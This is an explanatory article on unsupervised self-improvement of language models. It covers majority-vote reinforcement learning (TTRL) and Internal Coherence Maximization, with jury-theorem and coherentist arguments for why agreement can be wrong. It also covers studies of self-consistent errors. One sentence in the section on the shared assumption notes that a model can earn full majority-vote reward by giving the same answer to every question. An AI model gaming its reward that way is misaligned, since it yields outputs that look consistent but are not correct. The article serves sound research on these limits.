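# Why Unsupervised Self-Improvement Can Fail: Spurious Coherence, Consistent Falsehoods and Wrong Consensus

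## How a model can be trained on its own agreement

Unsupervised self-improvement methods train or steer a language model using only its own outputs or the internal activations behind them, without correct answers or an outside program to check the work. Most of these methods reward agreement. The model answers one question many times, or labels many related statements, and training pushes it towards the answers that fit together. In 2025 and 2026, several such methods came close to the results of training on correct answers, and in some cases beat training on labels from ordinary human annotators. They can also fail without any visible sign, because answers can agree and still be wrong.

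### Why train without labels

Developers first pretrain a language model by training a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting pretrained model, or base model, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It has learned a great deal about arithmetic, history and human preferences, because predicting text about these things requires that knowledge. But it is still a poor assistant, since its training text contains wrong answers as well as right ones, and often follows a question with another question. In a second stage, post-training, developers steer the model towards the behavior they want.

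Post-training usually depends on people, who write example answers, compare pairs of answers, or supply the solution to a math problem. A known correct answer is called a gold label. Gold labels cost money, but a more serious problem is that people cannot judge the answers to some tasks at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that on such tasks a model can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations or to exploit flaws in human feedback. In one of their experiments, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached about 80% when it learned from gold labels, but fell well short of that when it learned from the annotators. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people find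 outputs harder to check as the reasoning gets longer and the tasks approach expert difficulty.

One option is to train the model on pseudo-labels, which are answers that the model supplies itself and that training treats as correct. This is circular in the sense that it adds no new facts. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision comes from pretraining, which has already given the model leanings about which answers go together. On this view, the methods mostly draw out what the model has already learned, which researchers call elicitation.

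### Rewarding the majority answer

The most widely used method of this kind relies on reinforcement learning. Here the trainer does not show the model an answer to imitate. The model produces several responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update depends on how each response compares with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group have an average of $\bar{r}$ and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $s$, a response with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

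$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

and the update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If all responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

With gold labels, the reward is 1 for a response whose final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Majority-vote reward works the same way, except that the model's most frequent answer replaces the known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version test-time reinforcement learning because it trains on the test questions, without the answers.

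1. Sample many responses to each question in a batch. Zuo and colleagues drew 64.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, ignoring the reasoning, and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that ends in that answer and 0 to every other.
4. Update the model on these rewards (Zuo and colleagues used 32 of the 64 responses), then return to step 1 with the updated model.

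Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem, and five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The pseudo-label is the majority answer, 12. The mean reward is 0.625, so each response ending in 12 has an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29. The update makes 12 more likely whether or not it is correct. If it is correct, a gold label would have produced the same update. But if the correct answer is 15, the update makes the only two correct responses less likely.

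Step 4 separates this loop from older self-training, in which a model voted once or a few times and then learned from those fixed labels. Here the model votes again after each update, so the pseudo-labels can improve or worsen with the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed the same loop at about the same time.

Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, on the 500 competition-style problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. Its pass@1, the accuracy of a single sampled answer, rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest, it rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples (maj@64) also rose on MATH-500, from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures that Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*,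 take from the TTRL experiments. A model that had only learned to give its original majority answer every time would have stopped at about 66%. Zuo and colleagues also trained on the same 500 questions with gold labels, and the TTRL curve came close to that one.

These scores come from the questions the model trained on, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. But Zuo and colleagues also found gains on benchmarks that the model had not trained on. Shafayat and colleagues used held-out contest problems in their main comparison of majority-vote reward with gold-label training. With two of their three training sets, majority-vote reward matched the peak accuracy of gold-label training. With the third, it reached about 75% of the final gold-label performance before accuracy began to fall.

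The method did not help everywhere. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a smaller model on each part, the gain shrank from 45 percentage points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest. They attributed the smaller gain to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder material, as one would expect with a method that adds no outside knowledge.

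### Searching for labels that predict one another

Voting needs many answers to the same question, all short enough to compare. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm from Wen and colleagues, instead looks for agreement across different questions. Each item in its dataset is a claim to mark true or false, such as "this solution to this math problem is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". ICM searches for a complete set of labels in which each label can be predicted from the others and no labels contradict each other.

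For the first property, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the pretrained model all the other claims with their labels as examples in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labeled dataset, $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability under the pretrained model. The sum is close to zero when the model can predict each label from the others, and strongly negative when it cannot. Labels should score well when they all follow a single concept the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

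The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for four ways of labeling three claims: (a) 7 + 5 = 12, (b) 7 + 5 = 13, and (c) 6 + 3 = 9.

| Labels for a, b, c | Probability of each label given the other two | Mutual predictability | Contradiction penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true | 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
| true, true, true | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | −0.61 | 2 | −2.61 |
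| false, true, false | 0.40, 0.30, 0.40 | −3.04 | 0 | −3.04 |
| true, false, false | 0.60, 0.70, 0.10 | −3.17 | 0 | −3.17 |

On mutual predictability alone, the winner is the labeling that marks everything true. A model that sees two claims with the label "true" has some tendency to expect a third, whatever the claim says. This is why ICM needs the second property, logical consistency. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right, so labeling (a) and (b) both true costs a penalty. (The count runs over ordered pairs, so one contradiction counts as 2.) The full score is

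$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\alpha = 1$, as in the table, the correct labeling wins. The third row deserves a look too. It reverses every label, and it contains no contradiction. Only the pretrained model's own leaning, its sense of what people usually mean by "true", counts against it.

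In practice, Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$. That would make the penalty in the toy example far too small, and the all-true labeling would win with a score of about −33 against −56. They found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in real datasets, so they added a repair step. When two labels contradict each other, the algorithm tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair that scores best.

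No computer can try every labeling of a few thousand claims, so ICM builds its set up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a handful of claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, favoring those with a logical link to claims already in the set, and give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the current labels.
3. Repair any contradictions that the new label has caused.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down by an amount $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $\exp(-\Delta/T)$.
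5. Lower the "temperature" $T$, so that the search tolerates fewer bad steps as it goes on, and return to step 2.

The algorithm occasionally accepts a worse score, as in the search technique simulated annealing, so that it can escape from a poor start. It can also return to a claim and change its label. In the experiments it needed between two and four steps per claim. The last step is to fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels as though people had supplied them.

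Wen and colleagues tested ICM on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, where the task was to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 77.0% accuracy after training on ICM's labels and 78.1% after training on gold labels. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised method designed to find truth in a model's internal activations, reached 67.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.0% with ICM and 65.5% with crowdsourced human labels. ICM also came within about a point of gold labels on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

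In the Alpaca result, ICM beat human labels that each recorded one annotator's opinion, while the test standard was the majority of four. The advantage disappeared against better labels. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses for reinforcement learning, and then used the reward model to train an assistant built on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant performed about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Wen and colleagues also built a task to make ICM fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM's accuracy was no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

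### How much of this is ICM?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examined which parts of ICM account for its performance. The paper measured each method by how much it closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and the same model with many gold-labeled examples.

Their weakest method filled the prompt with randomly labeled examples. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, yet this method closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example performed within one percentage point of gold-labeled examples. A good part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from showing a base model the task and the answer format.

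On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels stalled at around 61%, while gold-labeled examples reached about 68%. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping. The model labels a batch of claims without examples, some of those labels become the examples in the prompt for a second batch, and the second batch supplies the examples for a third. Combined with a rule that removes contradictions after each round, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. These results are about as good as ICM's, but ICM took hours to label 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

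The useful ingredients seem to be a cue about the task, the reuse of the model's own predictions, and a consistency rule that bans contradictions. An explicit search for mutual predictability looks unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had concluded that mutual predictability was the most important term, although in their own tests on Alpaca, the search almost always ended in identical labels without the consistency rule. The two positions are closer than they sound, because bootstrapping picks each new label in light of earlier ones, which probably raises mutual predictability as a side effect.

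Shrivastava and colleagues' comparison with ICM is weakened by its use of the published ICM scores, which a flaw in the original prompt format may have lowered. They used those scores because they could not reproduce ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then dropped to about 46% before the run had finished. Another limit they found probably matters more. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by about ten percentage points with gold labels. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, mostly nothing, or fell to 50–55%, which is near chance. Gold labels in that quantity probably teach a model something new, which pseudo-labels cannot do.

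### The shared assumption

All these methods use agreement as a stand-in for truth. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards that a model can generate for itself into those that measure agreement between samples and those that measure confidence within a single response. Both kinds assume that what the model repeats, or is sure of, tends to be correct. Whether that holds depends on the model and the questions, and the training signal cannot test it. Extra samples only settle which answer the model gives most often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority vote into noise from too few samples and bias in the majority answer itself, and notes that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

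Agreement can fail to indicate truth in several ways. A model may make the same mistake on every attempt, making the vote unanimous but wrong. It may have learned a misconception from human writing, which other models are then likely to share. The labels that fit together best may follow some property other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most methods, when asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, sorted them by political leaning. Training can also destroy an initial link between agreement and truth because, as Shafayat and colleagues observe, a model can earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question.

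## When agreement is evidence of truth

Two bodies of theory, both much older than language models, address when agreement indicates truth. One is about people voting on the same question and is directly relevant to majority-vote reward. The other comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and is about sets of claims that support one another. It is directly relevant to methods such as ICM, which look for labels that predict one another.

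### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet studied a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem, in the modern form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), has two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ must be greater than one half. The voters' errors must also be independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. The probability of a correct majority among an odd number $n$ of voters is then

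$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it rises towards 1 as the group grows. If voters are worse than chance, the same formula falls towards 0.

| Number of voters | Majority right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

This follows from the law of large numbers. If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is about 61, and chance rarely brings it below the 51 needed for a majority. If the probability is 0.4, the expected number is about 40, and chance just as rarely raises it to 51. Owen, Grofman and Feld extended both results to voters of unequal ability. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if the voters' average competence is above one half, and 0 if it is below.

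The vote count does not show which of these situations a group is in. Goodin, a political philosopher, observes that if 60% of a large electorate supports a proposition, the average voter's chance of being right must be either 0.60 or 0.40. Telling which it is requires knowing something about the voters beforehand.

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers, which makes the first condition easier to meet. If the most frequent answer wins, the correct one only has to be more probable than each wrong answer, even if its probability is below one half. A group whose members are right 20% of the time will still choose the correct answer if their mistakes are spread over twenty other answers, but it will fail if a quarter of its members make the same mistake.

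### Many samples from one model

A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it assigns, so two attempts at the same question can end in different answers. If each attempt starts from the same prompt and has no access to the others, the attempts are independent given the question, so Condorcet's independence condition holds exactly for each question separately.

His competence condition is the one that can fail. For a given question, a model with fixed parameters has a fixed probability of reaching each final answer. As one draws more samples, the observed frequencies approach these probabilities, and the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is true.

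An invented example shows the effect on a whole test. On 70% of the questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and spreads its mistakes over different wrong answers. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6.

| | Share of questions | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
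| Easier questions | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Misleading questions | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Whole test | 100% | 55% | 70% |

Voting raises accuracy by 15 percentage points overall, with 21 points gained on the easier questions and 6 lost on the misleading ones. A single sample has some chance of being right on a misleading question, but in a vote of 64 samples, the number used in TTRL, the right answer has less than one chance in 10,000 of beating the favored wrong one.

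The errors that remain are also harder to notice. Repeating the whole vote gives the same answer almost every time on both kinds of question. The winning answer gets about 70% of the votes on the easier questions and 60% on the misleading ones, but with 64 samples, chance moves each share by about six points. If training rewards the winning answers, even that difference can disappear.

### Votes with a common cause

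Across the whole test, the samples are not independent. If one sample is wrong, the question is more likely to be misleading, so the next sample is more likely to be wrong too. In the example, two samples are both right on 35.5% of questions, compared with 30.3% for independent samples of the same accuracy, which is a correlation of about 0.21. With enough independent voters who were each right 55% of the time, the vote would approach perfect accuracy, but the model's vote levels off at 70%.

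Researchers have studied correlated votes since the 1980s, and their results depend on where the correlation comes from. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a large majority still finds the truth if the average correlation is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves a more general version for many voting rules and more than two answers. Its main condition is that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This can happen when each voter is influenced by only a few acquaintances, since most pairs in a large society are then nearly independent. It does not happen with repeated samples from one model, because the thousandth sample is as strongly correlated with the first as the second was.

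Even weak correlation between votes can cancel much of the benefit of adding voters. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, derived a formula for juries with equally competent members and the same correlation between every pair. If eleven jurors are each right with probability 0.6, the formula implies that the majority is right 75% of the time when their votes are uncorrelated and 64% of the time when the correlation is 0.1. The eleven correlated jurors are slightly less accurate than three independent jurors of the same competence. The formula leaves out any dependence that appears only among three or more jurors, and Kaniovski also found a family of voting patterns in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Pairwise correlation alone is therefore not enough to predict how accurate a majority will be.

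The closest parallel to sampling from one model is a jury whose members have all seen the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair blown to a crime scene. Adding jurors does not help, because they all rely on the same hair. In the model, jurors vote independently once the evidence is fixed, and each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List proved that, as jurors are added, the majority converges on the ideal reading, so its accuracy converges on the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

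For a language model, the shared evidence is whatever it has learned in training, and each sample is another reading of that evidence. But the model's most likely answer may not be the best reading. If so, the vote will fall short even of Dietrich and List's limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why describing the situation more carefully rarely restores Condorcet's optimistic conclusion. Votes are independent only once all their common causes are fixed, such as the evidence, the concepts voters share and the heat in the courtroom. A description detailed enough to fix these causes makes the independence condition plausible, but the competence condition then fails because some of the cases it picks out are misleading, and voters do worse than chance in them. A broader description makes competence plausible but leaves the common causes free to vary, so the votes are not independent.

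Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, accept this and prove a more modest theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It replaces Condorcet's competence condition with a tendency to competence, which requires voters to be right with probability 0.6 in at least as many cases as they are right with probability 0.4, and likewise for 0.7 and 0.3, and so on. Accuracy then rises with group size up to a limit, which is the share of cases in which voters do better than chance plus half the share in which they are exactly at chance. The 70% limit in the example above is of this kind.

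Without the tendency condition, voting can lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.95 on 70% of two-answer questions and with probability 0.4 on the rest. One sample is right 78.5% of the time. A majority vote over many samples is right only 70% of the time, because it gains just 3.5 points on the first group, where the model was already nearly perfect, and loses 12 on the second, where the model was wrong slightly more often than right.

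Using several different models removes some shared causes of error but leaves others, such as overlapping training text. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes the remaining error as a "shared-error floor", the fraction of questions on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. This fraction was close to zero on competition mathematics but about 14% on one broad knowledge test. Human crowds have limits too, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) notes that the average or median of professional forecasts is often only modestly better than one randomly chosen member's forecast.

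### Two witnesses

Voting theory is mostly about large groups, but two witnesses are enough to show how much a single instance of agreement is worth. They are asked a question with ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. Each witness is right half of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. If both name the same answer, how likely is it to be correct?

Both witnesses are right with probability 0.25. Both are wrong with probability 0.25 as well, but they choose the same wrong answer in only one of nine such cases, which comes to about 0.028. Given that they agree, the answer is correct with probability $0.25 / (0.25 + 0.028) = 0.90$. More generally, for witnesses who are each right with probability $r$,

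$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/9}$$

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions about the witnesses.

| Witnesses | Probability that the agreed answer is correct |
|---|---|
| Each right half the time, independent | 0.90 |
| The same, but the second copies the first one time in five | 0.71 |
| The same, but the second always copies the first | 0.50 |
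| Independent, but all mistakes fall on one popular wrong answer | 0.50 |
| Independent, each right one time in ten (pure chance) | 0.10 |

If the second witness copies the first, the second report adds nothing, and the probability is the same as with one witness. The popular wrong answer has the same effect even though neither witness influences the other and each is right or wrong independently, because false agreement is now as common as true agreement. Agreement was strong evidence in the first case because two mistaken witnesses would probably have told different stories.

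Two samples from one model usually fall between the extremes. In the 70/30 example, a single sample is right with probability 0.55. If two samples agree, the probability rises to about 0.77, assuming for simplicity that scattered mistakes never coincide. With ten possible answers, agreement between two fully independent witnesses of the same accuracy would raise it to 0.93. Agreement between samples is evidence of truth here because samples agree more often on easier questions. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, and more samples cannot raise the probability above a limit set by the mixture of questions.

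### Whether coherence can start from nothing

The witness model comes from a dispute about what justifies beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how they fit together and don't need a foundation of beliefs that are secure on their own. An old objection is that a consistent fairy tale also fits together. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used witnesses to explain why coherence might still point to truth. In a 1946 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis considers several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Unless they are telling the truth, "this agreement is highly unlikely", since each liar could have chosen from a vast number of false stories. Their reports can therefore establish a conclusion together even though each is weak evidence on its own.

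Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own, however slight. Laurence BonJour, the leading coherentist of the 1980s, argued in a 1985 book that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement makes truth-telling the only available explanation, even if no single report deserves any trust to begin with. If he were right, coherence could create justification where there was none.

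Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that it cannot, given the usual definitions. Let $A$ be the claim, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two witnesses' reports that $A$ is true. If the reports are independent given the truth or falsity of $A$, Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}$$

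The first factor is the odds of $A$ before any reports, and each of the others measures how much one report favors $A$. In the ten-answer example, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and each report multiplies them by 9, which gives final odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. A worthless report is equally likely whether $A$ is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The odds therefore stay the same however many worthless reports agree, as in the last row of the table.

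Defenders of coherentism have attacked both premises of the proof. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, argues that BonJour meant something weaker by a lack of credibility, namely that a witness is as likely to be wrong as right. If a question has ten equally likely answers, such a witness still raises the probability of the reported answer from 0.1 to 0.5, so agreement between such witnesses is evidence for the answer they report. But this reading brings BonJour's position very close to Lewis's.

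Huemer later gave up his own refutation and questioned the definition of independence. Agreement between witnesses can be informative even when each report is worthless on its own. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and there is a 10% chance that both witnesses always tell the truth and a 90% chance that both always give a random wrong answer. One report alone is right one time in ten, which is no better than guessing. But truthful witnesses always agree, and the others agree only one time in nine, so agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.1 to 0.5. The witnesses' reliability is linked, so agreement is a sign that both are reliable. Whether such witnesses should count as independent is partly a matter of definition. The example also depends on a substantial assumption about what kinds of witness there are, which their agreement cannot establish.

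Ted Poston argues instead that the proof reflects the limits of probability theory and does not affect accounts of coherence based on explanation. His argument may save coherentism as a theory of justification, but it is of little use for methods such as ICM, whose score consists mainly of probabilities.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

Suppose, then, that every source has some credibility and that all of them are independent. We might naturally hope that the more coherent of two sets of claims is also more likely to be true. Lewis called a set coherent if each claim in it becomes more probable when we assume the others are true. This is very close to the mutual predictability that ICM maximizes.

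Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point with a simple case. One source reports that Tweety is a bird, and another that Tweety cannot fly. These two claims are in tension until a third source reports that Tweety is a penguin, which reconciles them. But all three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone, because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong, so the more coherent set is the less probable one.

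Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson found the flaw in 2002. Klein and Warfield had ignored the reports when they compared the probabilities of the two sets of claims, although the third report is itself evidence. In an invented example, Tweety comes from a collection in which 2% of the animals are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 47% are birds that fly, 45% are other flightless animals and 5% are other flying animals. Each source is four times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Before any reports, "flightless bird" has a probability of 3% and "penguin" 2%, as Klein and Warfield's argument requires. After two sources report that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, the probability that both claims are true is 11%. After a third reports that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are true is 25%. The larger, more coherent set is therefore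 more probable given its three reports than the smaller set is given its two.

In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence always ranks sets of claims by how likely they are to be true, even if the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable, and the sets were equally probable beforehand. Their proof uses pairs of sets in which the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more probable. The following pair, with invented numbers, has this property. Each set contains three claims, each reported by a different witness.

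| | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three claims are true | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exactly two true | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 0 | 0.90 |
| None true | 0.70 | 0 |
| Probability that all are true after reports from good witnesses | 83% | 92% |
| The same after reports from poor witnesses | 35% | 31% |

Good witnesses are a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, and poor witnesses are half as likely. With good witnesses, the main danger is a single mistake, which is possible in set S but not in set T. With poor witnesses, two mistakes together are no longer so unlikely, and set T is the one exposed to them. A coherence measure based only on the claims must rank S and T the same way in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. Calling the sets equally coherent does not help, because they would then have to be equally probable.

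Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 using just two witnesses who make the same claim. Their reliability is unknown at first, and their agreement is evidence about it. An improbable claim is less likely to be true to begin with, but agreement on it is more surprising and so is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable they seemed at first. Olsson showed that for any coherence measure that gives different scores to different cases of such agreement, there is an initial reliability at which the less coherent case is more probable.

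Some critics reply that these theorems hold too little fixed. Olsson's theorem, for instance, allows the prior probability of the claim to vary between the cases. This objection is perhaps the most promising way to resist the results, but if one holds enough fixed, coherence will track truth by definition. Others reject the assumption that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. That would mean giving up the plain idea that coherence depends on how the contents of the reports fit together.

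A third group accepts the theorems but denies that they matter much in practice. Staffan Angere's computer simulations support this view. For almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most comparisons. Coherence can therefore be a useful rule of thumb, even though the theorems show that it doesn't guarantee higher probability.

Rules of thumb are less safe, however, when an algorithm optimizes for them. A person who compares two witness reports will mostly meet ordinary cases, but an algorithm that searches thousands of labelings for the highest score will find the exceptions if they score well. Angere's simulations also do not remove the need for credible sources. The labels in such a search all come from one pretrained model, so their agreement is much closer to one witness repeating a story than to several independent witnesses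 telling the same one.

Contradiction is better evidence than coherence in one respect. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, no matter how reliable their sources are or how much the sources have copied from one another. The consistency rules in ICM and in bootstrapping therefore have a firmer basis than the search for labels that predict one another. But a contradiction does not show which claim is false.

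## Errors that a model repeats, and misconceptions it shares with people

A consistent falsehood is a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples or rewordings of the question. Taking more votes cannot correct it.

### Errors that survive repeated sampling

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) first took each model's greedy response to a question, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. When that response was wrong, they sampled 15 more with some randomness. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 responses meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if even one differed.

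They ran this test on nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong every time. Unanimous answers may be just as reliable in larger models, which presumably also give more unanimous correct answers, but scale has not removed the errors that a vote cannot correct.

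The definition misses many errors that would win a vote. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, all 15 extra samples will match it only about one time in five. If the probability is 0.6, they will almost never all match. Either answer would still win nearly every vote of 64 samples, so these counts understate the problem for majority-vote reward.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector. The first uses the probability of the tokens in the response, and the second asks the model whether its own answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled responses. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize errors from the model's activations. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random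 wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors because it flags answers that vary, and Tan and colleagues had selected errors that did not. The probe's score of 0.79 is well above chance, so the model's activations differ somewhat between a consistent falsehood and a correct answer. But the probe needed gold labels to find the difference, and its score fell to 0.73 when those labels came from the trivia questions instead.

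### What makes a wrong majority so large

When a wrong answer wins a vote, some agreement is automatic, because the winner must have more votes than any other answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this agreement from agreement that has other causes. They took batches of 50 answers to the same question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, kept the batches in which a wrong answer had won, and compared the winner's average share of the votes with two simulations.

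1. In the first, every vote is independent and is right as often as the model really is on that question. Wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong answers.
2. In the second, votes are still independent, but wrong votes follow the model's own preferences among the wrong answers to that question. Zhang and colleagues estimated these preferences from other batches, so that no batch helped to predict itself.

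The first simulation produced only 34–55% of the agreement in the real data. The second produced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, and 59–78% on AIME, where the questions have no options and the answer is a number. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, the published figures imply that the winning wrong answer took about 87% of the votes on average, compared with 38% in the first simulation and 79% in the second. So most of the agreement on these questions comes from a single attractive wrong option, which differs from question to question.

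Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on five open models, using one fixed prompt. The second simulation now accounted for all of the agreement on both benchmarks. It overshot by up to 6%, which they traced to estimating the preferences from few batches. This result is expected, because samples from a fixed prompt are independent for any one question.

The unexplained part of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data may therefore come from how the answers were collected. Fifty-three people collected them, each with their own prompts. Different prompts could favor different wrong answers, and averaging over them would make the preferences look weaker than they were in any one batch. A third simulation, which let the preferences vary between batches, produced more than enough agreement on AIME. But the GPT-4.1 and open-model data differ in both the models and the sampling procedure, so comparing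 them cannot show which difference matters.

In the GPT-4.1 data, a large majority was still some evidence that an answer was correct. In batches with high agreement, the majority answer was right 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. That was 1.2 to 3.6 times the usual rate.

### Errors that survive rewording

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly cannot show whether an error depends on how the question is presented. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt without changing its meaning. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, reordered the worked examples before the question, or had another model paraphrase the text. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time.

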